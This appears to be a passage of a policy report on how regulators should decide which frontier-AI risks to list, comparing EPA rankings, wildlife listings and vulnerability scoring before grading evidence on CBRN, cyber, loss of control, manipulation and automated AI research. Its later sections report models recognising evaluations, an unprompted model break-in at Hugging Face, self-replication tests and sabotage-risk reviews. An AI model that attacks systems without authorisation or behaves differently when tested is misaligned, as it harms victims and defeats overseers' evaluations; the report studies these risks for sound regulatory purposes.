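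About 75 of the agency's managers and experts divided environmental problems into 31 areas, such as hazardous air pollutants and pesticide residues on food. Over about nine months, four groups each ranked the areas by a different type of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls. They did not try to combine the four rankings, and no problem ranked high on all of them.

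The staff then compared their rankings with the agency's effort and with national opinion polls.

| Problem | Risk, according to EPA staff | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
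| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Pesticides | High or medium on most measures | Low | Medium |

Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by EPA's outside science advisers, explains that people told Congress what worried them, Congress passed laws in response, and EPA spent its money carrying out those laws. GAO, the federal auditor, added that the dozen or so environmental statutes left EPA little flexibility to set priorities by risk. EPA might therefore have to work on waste sites even when its experts knew that indoor air was more dangerous than most of them.

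Some of the mismatch is easier to defend than it looks. Industrial water pollution posed a fairly low risk partly because EPA had spent years controlling it, and it could have become dangerous again if the agency had stopped. That defense doesn't apply to hazardous waste sites, whose risks appeared low even without a long history of effort. Other problems were hardly EPA's job, since a separate commission regulated consumer products and EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air. The study's rankings also didn't account for how easily anybody could reduce each risk, so a high ranking didn't prove that more spending would help.

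The rankings relied heavily on judgement. The staff had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, for example, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. They had to guess whether the 30 were the worst or only the best studied. EPA's advisers thought the study was more valuable for getting the agency to compare risks at all than for the accuracy of its rankings.

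Some of those judgements still look sound. The staff ranked global warming high for its effects on ecosystems when the public was barely concerned about it, though they ranked it low for health, which now looks like a mistake. They were also right to worry about indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. EPA later estimated that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States.

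### The case for listening to public concern

The staff deliberately left out some things that people care about, including whether they chose to take a risk, how familiar it was, and whether it fell unfairly on some groups. Paul Slovic, who worked with Lichtenstein on the 1978 study, argued in 1987 that differences like these explain much of the gap between how experts and the public rate risks. Experts' ratings mostly followed expected deaths, while other people also considered things like dread, the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. In one survey, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

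A family living next to a leaking waste site did not choose the risk and gets nothing in return for it. The family may reasonably believe that the company responsible should clean up the site, even if the expected number of cancers is small. An expert who ranks the site by cancers alone is also making a value judgement, that consent and fairness don't count.

This is a good argument for adding consent and fairness to the listing criteria, but a weaker one for following public attention, because the public notices only some unfair risks. Factory workers often have little choice about the chemicals they breathe, but their exposure ranked only in the middle of the public's concerns. A regulator who cares about unfairness can assess it directly for every hazard, including those that never make the news. For AI, that would have meant assessing how far discrimination by models falls on groups who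 can't avoid it, whether or not civil society groups wrote letters about it.

### Appealing animals

A government might also try to use the law to keep attention from influencing its hazard list. The US Endangered Species Act requires officials to decide whether to list a species based solely on the best available scientific information. But public opinion and an animal's appearance can still indirectly affect its chances of being listed, according to Choices, a magazine about agricultural and resource economics.

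Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, tested statistically which characteristics of a species predicted the government's decisions about protection and spending. Scientific characteristics, such as how endangered a species was and whether it was the only member of its genus, mattered much less than what they called "visceral" ones, such as body size and whether people regard the species as a higher form of life.

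*Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman, 1994), an earlier version of the work, found a strong bias towards large, well-known birds and mammals. The bald eagle, the Florida scrub jay and the grizzly bear received a great deal of attention even though they were relatively safe, while eels, toads and all plants received very little.

If a toad has to be much closer to extinction than a bear before anybody lists it, listed toads and listed bears differ in ways that can distort a comparison of government spending on them. Borck later re-estimated the models with more recent and complete data, and proposed a way to allow for this selection. There is also a case for spending more on bears, since people may value them more than eels, and protecting the large area of forest that a bear needs also protects whatever else lives there. But the law required officials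 to list species on scientific grounds, so any who wanted to favour popular animals should have had to argue for it.

The science-only rule probably failed to stop attention from shaping the list because it governs only the final decision. Before that, somebody has to study a species, collect evidence that it is declining and propose it for listing, and biologists and campaigners are more likely to do this for an eagle than for an eel. A regulator of frontier models could likewise write sound listing criteria and still end up with a list of fashionable risks, if those were the only ones anyone had paid to investigate.

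### How far a legal list lags behind a scientific one

International wildlife trade offers a clearer comparison because separate bodies keep the scientific list and the legal list. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which grades species by risk of extinction. Governments restrict trade in species listed under a treaty called CITES. Adding a species requires agreement from two-thirds of the member countries voting at a conference that meets only every two or three years.

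Eyal Frank and David Wilcove studied 958 species that the Red List classed as threatened at least partly by international trade. They found that 28 percent had no protection under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, according to Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019). About 62 percent of the species had waited as long as 19 years for protection, or were still waiting up to 24 years after scientists first considered them. The most threatened species waited as long as the others.

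However, CITES had protected 36 percent of the species before they reached the Red List. Faunalytics' *Threatened Species Often Wait Years For Legal Protection*, a summary for animal advocates, explains that this often happened because the treaty had listed a whole genus or family. It also reports that CITES covered 96 percent of the species under the heaviest pressure from hunting and collecting, which suggests that governments do respond to the clearest cases. The gaps were among species with slightly lower scores, many still endangered or critically endangered. Faunalytics adds that being on the Red List can leave a species worse off if CITES doesn't cover it, because traffickers learn that it is both rare and legal to trade.

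Frank and Wilcove wanted every such species to get a prompt vote. *Criteria for CITES species protection*, a letter to Science, gives the example of the red pencilfish, a critically endangered aquarium fish that hadn't had one. Automatic listing would go too far, because trade may be a minor threat to some of these species, and a ban would do little for them. Listing may also not be enough. *More than 900 at-risk animal and plant species not covered*, from the University of Oxford, describes a later analysis that identified 1,307 species that CITES already lists but trade probably still threatens. The Oxford team designed its method so that anyone can repeat the comparison whenever the Red List changes, and use it to relax controls on recovered species.

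Both comparisons are possible only because IUCN and CITES keep separate lists. Scientists publish their assessment first, so outsiders can count the species that governments have left off the CITES list and measure how long each has waited to be listed. No public body keeps a scientific list of frontier model risks separate from the legal ones, so nobody can make the same calculation for the EU's Code or California's statute.

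### Checking a list against what happens

Most of these studies compare a list with experts' opinions about risk. Computer security is unusual because people can check a list against events. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of new software flaws every year, far more than anybody can fix at once, and attackers exploit only a small share of them. Security teams have three well-known ways to decide which to fix first:

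- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do.
- The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It adds a flaw only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation and something clear that users can do about it.
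- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

Two measures are useful for comparing them. Coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that the list caught. (The drafters of the EU's Code used the same word for something quite different, whether international frameworks already recognised a risk.) Efficiency is the share of the list's entries that attackers really did exploit. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 50 of them:

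| Method | Flaws on the list | Exploited flaws on the list | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 500 | 40 | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 40 ÷ 500 = 8% |
| Predicted exploitation | 50 | 30 | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |
| Known exploitation | 15 | 15 | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% | 15 ÷ 15 = 100% |

The severity list misses the fewest attacks, but a team that uses it has to fix 460 flaws that nobody exploits. The prediction list misses ten more attacks but takes a tenth of the work. The list of known exploited flaws wastes no effort, but it misses most attacks and can't protect the first victims, because a flaw is added only after someone has exploited it.

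Real figures look similar. FIRST, an association of security teams that publishes both CVSS and EPSS, compared both systems' scores for about 139,000 flaws on 1 October 2023 with attacks over the next 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have meant fixing 57 percent of all the flaws, with coverage of 82 percent and efficiency of 4 percent. Fixing every flaw with a predicted probability of at least 10 percent would have meant fixing fewer than 3 percent, with coverage of 63 percent and efficiency of 65 percent. CISA's catalogue had about 1,000 entries at the time, and attackers went after almost 3,900 flaws that month, so the catalogue could have covered at most about a quarter of those attacked.

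These results show how badly a list based on severity alone can perform. A severity score measures how bad an attack could be, and for more than half of all flaws it could be quite bad. EPSS estimates the probability of an attack but not the damage, so a team needs both measures to estimate risk. The attack data are also imperfect, because the sensors that collect them recognise known kinds of attack, including failed attempts, and can miss new ones.

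Outcomes can also make a good list look bad. If everybody promptly fixes the listed flaws, attackers will move on to other flaws, and the listed ones will look like false alarms. EPA's staff faced the same problem with industrial water pollution. If nobody ever uses a frontier model to build a biological weapon, the danger may never have been large, or the tests and safeguards may have worked.

FIRST could run its test because it had over a hundred thousand flaws, thousands of attacks and results within a month. An AI regulator with four listed risks and very few disasters can't run a comparable test on the list as a whole. It could come closest with cyber offence, where attacks are frequent enough to compare with what evaluators had predicted.

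### Mentions and incidents

Without a test like that, people have mostly judged whether AI risk lists are well chosen by counting how often documents mention a risk or how often someone has reported harm from it.

The best-known collection of risk mentions is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database's fourth version contains more than 1,700 risks from published frameworks. That total depends a good deal on how finely each framework divides its subject. The first version took about 770 categories from 43 frameworks, an average of about 18 each. In April 2025 the team added nine frameworks with about 600 categories, an average of about 67 each, and in December it added another nine with about 200. One long document can therefore add as many mentions as several short ones, even if its writers are no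 better informed.

Counting documents instead of categories avoids this problem, but the counts are similar for most risks. In the first version of the database, published in 2024, Peter Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into seven broad domains. Five of the domains each appeared in 68 to 76 percent of the documents. These included discrimination, misuse by malicious people, socioeconomic harm, and failures of AI systems, where the database puts loss of control. Such similar counts would be little help in deciding which risk to spend money testing.

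Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed academic work more selectively. They searched three databases, found 1,781 documents, and kept 86 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. From these they drew up 13 categories of systemic risk. Five roughly match the EU's specified risks: control, security, warfare (which includes CBRN weapons), information and democracy. The others include discrimination, environmental damage, concentration of power, economic disruption and harm to animals. They list the categories alphabetically, don't say how many papers discuss each, and take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible. A regulator can therefore use the review to notice a missing risk, but not to decide how much that risk matters.

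Incident records at least describe real events. The December update of the MIT database added two lists based on such records. One, by Li and colleagues, covers 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and the other covers 135 incidents involving chatbots. Li and colleagues found that most of the failures arose from how people used the systems and mostly harmed people other than the user. Fraud with fake voices and videos is a typical case. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues.

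The EU's list of specified risks doesn't follow either count. Discrimination appears in most of the documents and has a long record of harm, but the EU left it off. Frauds like the one in Hong Kong are common in incident databases, but most are too small for the Code's entry on manipulation. CBRN attacks and loss of control are on the list because of the harm they could cause, though few recorded incidents involve either. So the drafters didn't simply copy the risks people mention most, but they may have followed the narrower attention of the companies whose safety frameworks they built on.

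Incident counts also partly measure attention. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mostly on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. Some of that increase must come from more people using AI, and some from journalists writing more about it. A fake video of a politician is easy to report, but a woman whose loan application was rejected by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved, so her case may go unreported, like the diabetes deaths that never appeared in the Oregon newspaper. Uuk and colleagues conclude that most systemic risks from AI build up gradually. If so, an incident database misses much of what the AI Act is supposed to prevent.

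### Why counting fails for catastrophes

Suppose one hazard has a 1 percent chance each year of killing 100,000 people, and another kills 200 people every year in separate accidents. The first causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, five times as many as the second. But the first has a 90 percent chance of causing no deaths in the next ten years, while the second will add 2,000 entries to a database. A regulator who ranked the two by recorded harm would almost certainly make the mistake of ranking the second higher.

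A clean record is also weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the yearly chance of a disaster is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Three years without a disaster therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 63 percent. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 percent would take about 300 years without a disaster, and that assumes the chance stays constant even though frontier models keep changing.

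Near misses can help regulators revise hazard lists, but only if somebody examines what each one involved. A database that only counts incidents gives the same weight to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face as to a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Past harm can also lead planners to prepare for the wrong version of a hazard, as when British planners prepared for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus.

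Counting mentions has an advantage over counting incidents because it can include risks that have never materialized. However, a document that mentions a risk counts once whether its authors consider the risk nearly certain or barely possible, so the total doesn't measure probability, no matter how many documents are counted.

### How lists create false agreement

Counting mentions is even more misleading when the documents rely on each other, as AI risk lists often do. According to Recital 110 of the AI Act, its examples include risks that "international approaches" had already identified. Uuk and colleagues used the Act's term and examples to choose their search terms, and its definitions to organise what they found. They then offered the results to the people preparing guidance under the Act. The drafters of the Code would therefore have been wrong to treat the review as independent academic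 support for the recital.

The same people also appear in several places. Slattery, who led the MIT AI Risk Repository, also co-wrote the 86-paper review, which suggests combining its findings with the repository. The frameworks added to the repository in December include a paper the British government wrote for its 2023 AI summit, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. A reader could easily mistake these for independent judgements, as with the three American state laws.

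A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the errors in *n* estimates all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the estimates contain about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Nobody has measured it for AI lists, but if it were 0.5, ten lists would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and the 74 frameworks now in the MIT database to slightly less than two. Adding more lists would never raise the total above two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, the 74 would be equivalent to about nine.

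The review by Uuk and colleagues also found some categories that the recital doesn't name, such as concentration of power, environmental damage and harm to animals. The AI Act's examples can't explain why these appeared, so in one respect they are better evidence of what academics independently worry about than the categories that match the Act. Incident-based lists have a similar advantage, whatever their other faults, because incidents like the $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong happen whether or not the hazard is on a list.

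## How much evidence should it take to list a frontier model risk?

Counts of mentions and incidents can't settle whether a risk belongs on a list. A regulator can do better by comparing the harm that a listing would prevent with what the listing would cost. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability, in a given year, that frontier models contribute to the harm.
- *H* is the size of the harm, in money.
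- *r* is the share of the harm that listing the risk would avert.
- *C* is the yearly cost of the duties that come with the listing.

The expected harm each year is *p* × *H*, and listing the risk averts a share *r* of it. Listing is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means the probability *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*rH*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the duties cost €20 million a year, with ten providers each spending €2 million on tests and reports. Suppose also that the harm would be €50 billion and that listing would avert 10 percent of it. The threshold is then €20 million ÷ (0.1 × €50 billion), which is 0.4 percent a year, or once in 250 years. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion. At that rate, treating euros and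 dollars as equal, €50 billion corresponds to about 6,000 deaths.

The threshold depends heavily on *r*:

| Share of the harm averted | Yearly probability needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 40% |
| Less than 0.04% | Listing costs more than it saves even if the harm is certain |

A listing averts little harm if attackers can switch to a model whose provider ignores the law, if the required tests miss the danger, or if providers would have run the same tests anyway. The last condition is a problem for the EU's list, because the chairs of the Code initially preferred risks that companies already knew how to assess, and a legal duty changes the least for those risks. The duty still has some value, since a company can abandon a voluntary test, as OpenAI did when it stopped tracking persuasion. But a regulator who wanted the largest *r* would look first at serious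 risks that companies were neglecting.

The threshold depends just as much on the cost of listing. If a listing required only a €2 million initial test that averted the same share of the harm, the threshold would fall to 0.04 percent.

### What the rule leaves out

The €20 million covers what providers spend, but not the value of the work their testers would otherwise have done. If those specialists would have averted €30 million of expected harm a year by working on another hazard, the listing costs €50 million in total and the threshold rises to 1 percent. To judge an entry properly, a regulator therefore needs to know which tests it will displace.

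The rule also works only if somebody can estimate *p*. Suppose two equally credible experts put it at 0.01 percent and 2 percent. Their ordinary average is about 1 percent, which is above the 0.4 percent threshold, but their geometric mean, which gives less weight to high answers, is about 0.14 percent, which is below it. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected harm, but one extreme answer can push it over the threshold. If 99 experts say the probability is zero and one says 50 percent, the average is 0.5 percent and the risk goes on the list.

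Such disagreement is common. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16 percent.

The rule is little use for the largest harms. If *H* is €50 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.0004 percent a year, or one in 250,000. Nobody can distinguish that chance from one in ten million by asking experts, so almost any frightening scenario would pass. The regulator then has to rely on the quality of the evidence that the harm could happen at all.

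Finally, the rule adds up monetary losses regardless of who bears them. It treats a harm that costs 500 million people €100 each the same as one that kills about 6,000 people, because both come to €50 billion. It also understates the harm of discrimination, because a rejected loan may be a disaster for the applicant even if an economist would value the loss at a small sum. A regulator can give such losses more weight, but should publish that political choice separately from the estimates of *p* and *H*.

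### Five kinds of evidence

IARC rates human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately, which suggests a way to approach *p*. Five kinds of evidence could play similar roles for frontier models.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | That a harm or near miss has happened | Arrives late and misses whatever nobody detects or discloses |
| Uplift studies | How much a model helps people with a task | Slow, often small, and the task is only a proxy |
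| Model evaluations | What a model can do in a test | The score may not carry over to real use, and the model may recognise the test |
| Causal pathway | Which steps lead from a capability to a harm | A plausible account can conceal an unrealistic step |
| Forecasts | A figure for *p* | Experts disagree, and few outcomes exist to check them against |

An uplift study measures how much better people do a harmful task, or a safe proxy for it, with a model than without. This is the closest equivalent to the studies of people that IARC uses. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) finds that assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic relied on expert judgement without control groups, random assignment or thresholds set in advance. A company that sets no threshold beforehand can decide what counts as worrying after it sees the results. Even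 a good trial takes months, and by then providers have released better models.

Model evaluations are much faster, but their results depend on the test conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on how much computation a model may use during a test changes its measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A model can therefore score low because the tester set a low limit.

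A model that recognises a test can also behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it thought it was being tested. This matters a great deal when evaluators want to know what a model does when nobody is checking, or when the model might deliberately do badly, though it hardly matters when they are measuring knowledge the model shows openly. Evaluators should report how often a model recognised the test, and good results from a model that did so deserve less weight.

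A causal pathway sets out each step between a capability and a harm. For example, Righetti's model of a virus attack by one person or a very small group estimates how many people have the relevant training, how many of those could make a virus, how many would avoid being stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Readers can challenge each number separately, which they can't do with a general statement that biology is dangerous.

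Forecasts turn the other evidence into a number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a careful way to collect them called a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing each other's. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, which helps reduce overconfidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that suitable experts are scarce, that different groups of experts give different estimates, and that the problem of checking estimates against reality remains unsolved.

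Some researchers use language models in place of experts. The models' estimates vary far less than people's. In the survey comparison, the middle 90 percent of the models' estimates of existential risk ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, and estimates from newer models were closer together than those from older ones. This agreement is probably weak evidence, since developers train the models on much of the same text.

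Providers also control access to much of this evidence, including their usage records and unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

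Redaction can also change a report's message. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A regulator with the AI Office's power to demand information should read the private version before grading the evidence.

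The gradings below rate evidence as strong, moderate or weak. Evidence is strong if outsiders have measured a dangerous capability and people have already used it to cause serious harm. It is moderate if outsiders have measured the capability and can describe a credible route to large-scale harm, but the last part of that route is untested. It is weak if an important step has little support. As in IARC's classifications, the grade reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger.

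| Candidate | Best evidence | Largest gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Trials and evaluations in biology | Success in a real laboratory with current models | Moderate for biology, weak for nuclear and radiological harm |
| Cyber offence | Incidents and evaluations | How much damage models add | Strong |
| Loss of control | A serious near miss and evaluations | The step from an incident to lasting loss of control | Moderate |
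| Harmful manipulation | Large persuasion experiments | The step from changed opinions to large-scale harm | Weak |
| Automated AI research | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Any direct harm, and access to the redacted evidence | Moderate |

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

The most informative experiment is a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them leading models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

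Four people in the group with models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group without. With so few successes, a modest benefit could easily go undetected. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

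Results from computer-based tests look very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

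The usual explanation for the gap is that laboratory work needs practical skill that people can't learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found these errors in the trial's transcripts. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Regulators can therefore learn little about current models from the trial if bad advice was what held people back, but they can still learn a lot if the main problem was a lack of practical skill.

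*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. That may be true, but most novices in the 2025 trial struggled with fairly basic work. Repeating the trial with current models would do more to resolve this than further argument.

A small trial can't settle whether a risk belongs on the list. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices wrote plans with the help of either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, while acknowledging that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Those limitations are reasons to draw no conclusion. Comparing two models also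 can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

Recorded incidents are few and hard to interpret. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that worried the company. Doing legitimate research and preparing an attack can look much the same in a chat log.

Several groups have turned this evidence into probabilities. Righetti estimates that if models passed certain thresholds for helping with laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his work, and their median estimates were lower, with the chance rising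 from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Righetti's range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so 1.0 percent is a rough estimate.

A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts how likely people are to cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that kills 100,000. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models reached certain capabilities. At Righetti's rate, 100,000 deaths come to roughly $830 billion. With *C* at $20 million and *r* at 10 percent, the listing threshold is about 0.024 percent a year. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 50 times that, and listing would still be worthwhile if it averted only 0.2 percent of the added harm. The survey also asked how much various safeguards would lower the risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks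 from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Regulators need that kind of estimate for *r* but seldom have one.

The trial gives some reason to distrust these forecasts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the group with models to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Medians ranged from 16 percent among superforecasters, who did best, to 40 percent among virologists, who did worst. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

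These sources overlap, since Righetti is a senior author of the trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped with his survey and ran the other two. Nearly all of them are about biology. The evidence supports listing biological risks. It probably supports listing chemical ones as well, since the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates on some chemistry tasks too. Almost none of the evidence covers nuclear or radiological weapons, which share an entry with biological and chemical ones in the EU's Code, so a regulator should grade the four separately.

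### Cyber offence

Evaluators can test hacking skills realistically because a practice network behaves much like a real one. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models in 2023 could do tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. In 2025, models began completing tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

Recent incidents are further evidence that models can help with serious attacks, which few people now dispute. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved no human attacker.

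It is harder to say how much damage language models add. Hackers attacked companies long before these models existed, and a victim usually can't tell whether the attacker used one. RAND's uplift study on this question, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), recommends that security teams and AI companies build a shared database linking misuse of models to malicious activity online. Such a database would help fill the largest gap in the evidence.

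Cyberattacks are frequent enough that a regulator can replace *p* × *H* with an estimate of yearly losses. If models added €1 billion a year to the damage, a listing that averted 2 percent of that increase would cover its €20 million cost. Cyber offence therefore passes the rule even without a catastrophe. But the EU's entry covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so the €1 billion would have to exclude ordinary fraud and petty hacking.

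### Loss of control

Nobody has yet seen people permanently lose control of an AI system, so the evidence consists of near misses, tests of the abilities a model would need to escape human control, and arguments about why particular models are safe.

Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute found fast gains in skills related to self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. These tests show what a model could do if it tried or was told to, but not whether it would try. The break-in at Hugging Face is more informative about what models will try, because nobody had asked them to attack the company.

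Anthropic has published arguments about whether its models might sabotage the work they do. In 2025 it called the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. These outside reviews are valuable, but each covers one company's models for a few months, and the company chooses what the public sees.

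Test recognition does the most damage here. If models get better at spotting tests, reassuring results will become easier to obtain and less meaningful.

The listing rule doesn't help much with a harm this large. The better argument for listing loss of control is that there is now some evidence for each early part of the pathway. Models have the technical skill to get into other people's systems, and they have used it without permission at least once. No one yet knows whether they could keep control from people who were trying to take it back.

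### Harmful manipulation

Persuasion is one of the best-studied capabilities of language models. Researchers at the AI Security Institute published an experiment in *Science* with more than 76,000 participants (Longterm Wiki). Few experiments in this field are nearly as large. Conversations with models shifted people's political opinions, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

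But the participants had agreed to talk to a model about politics. In ordinary life, anyone who wants to change a voter's mind first has to get the voter's attention, and opponents are competing for it. A change of a few points on a questionnaire might fade within weeks, cancel out when both sides use similar tools, or decide a close election. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen, so it is good evidence of a capability but little evidence about *p* or *H*.

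The EU's definition also includes manipulation of a few powerful people. A model that misled a minister during a crisis could do enormous harm without persuading anybody else. We can learn little about that case from an experiment on thousands of ordinary people.

The EU could still have been right to list manipulation despite the weak grade. Companies have less reason to test for it than for weapons, so listing it could change their behavior more. With a high *r* and a modest *C*, a regulator can justify an entry on fairly thin evidence, provided the entry leads to better studies. The manipulation entry would be easier to defend if the AI Office published the pathway it had in mind and said which steps it wanted providers to test.

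### Automated AI research

The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research became much stronger in November 2026. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR thought AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did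 not explain it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument runs as follows:

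- A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If growth in compute hasn't changed, methods must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
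- Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which might raise the figure to about 10.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is strikingly close to the calculated figure, but both numbers are uncertain. The calculation depends on labour and compute being equally important, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. METR (2026) had raised the second problem in May, when it criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier report about the same risk. It also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

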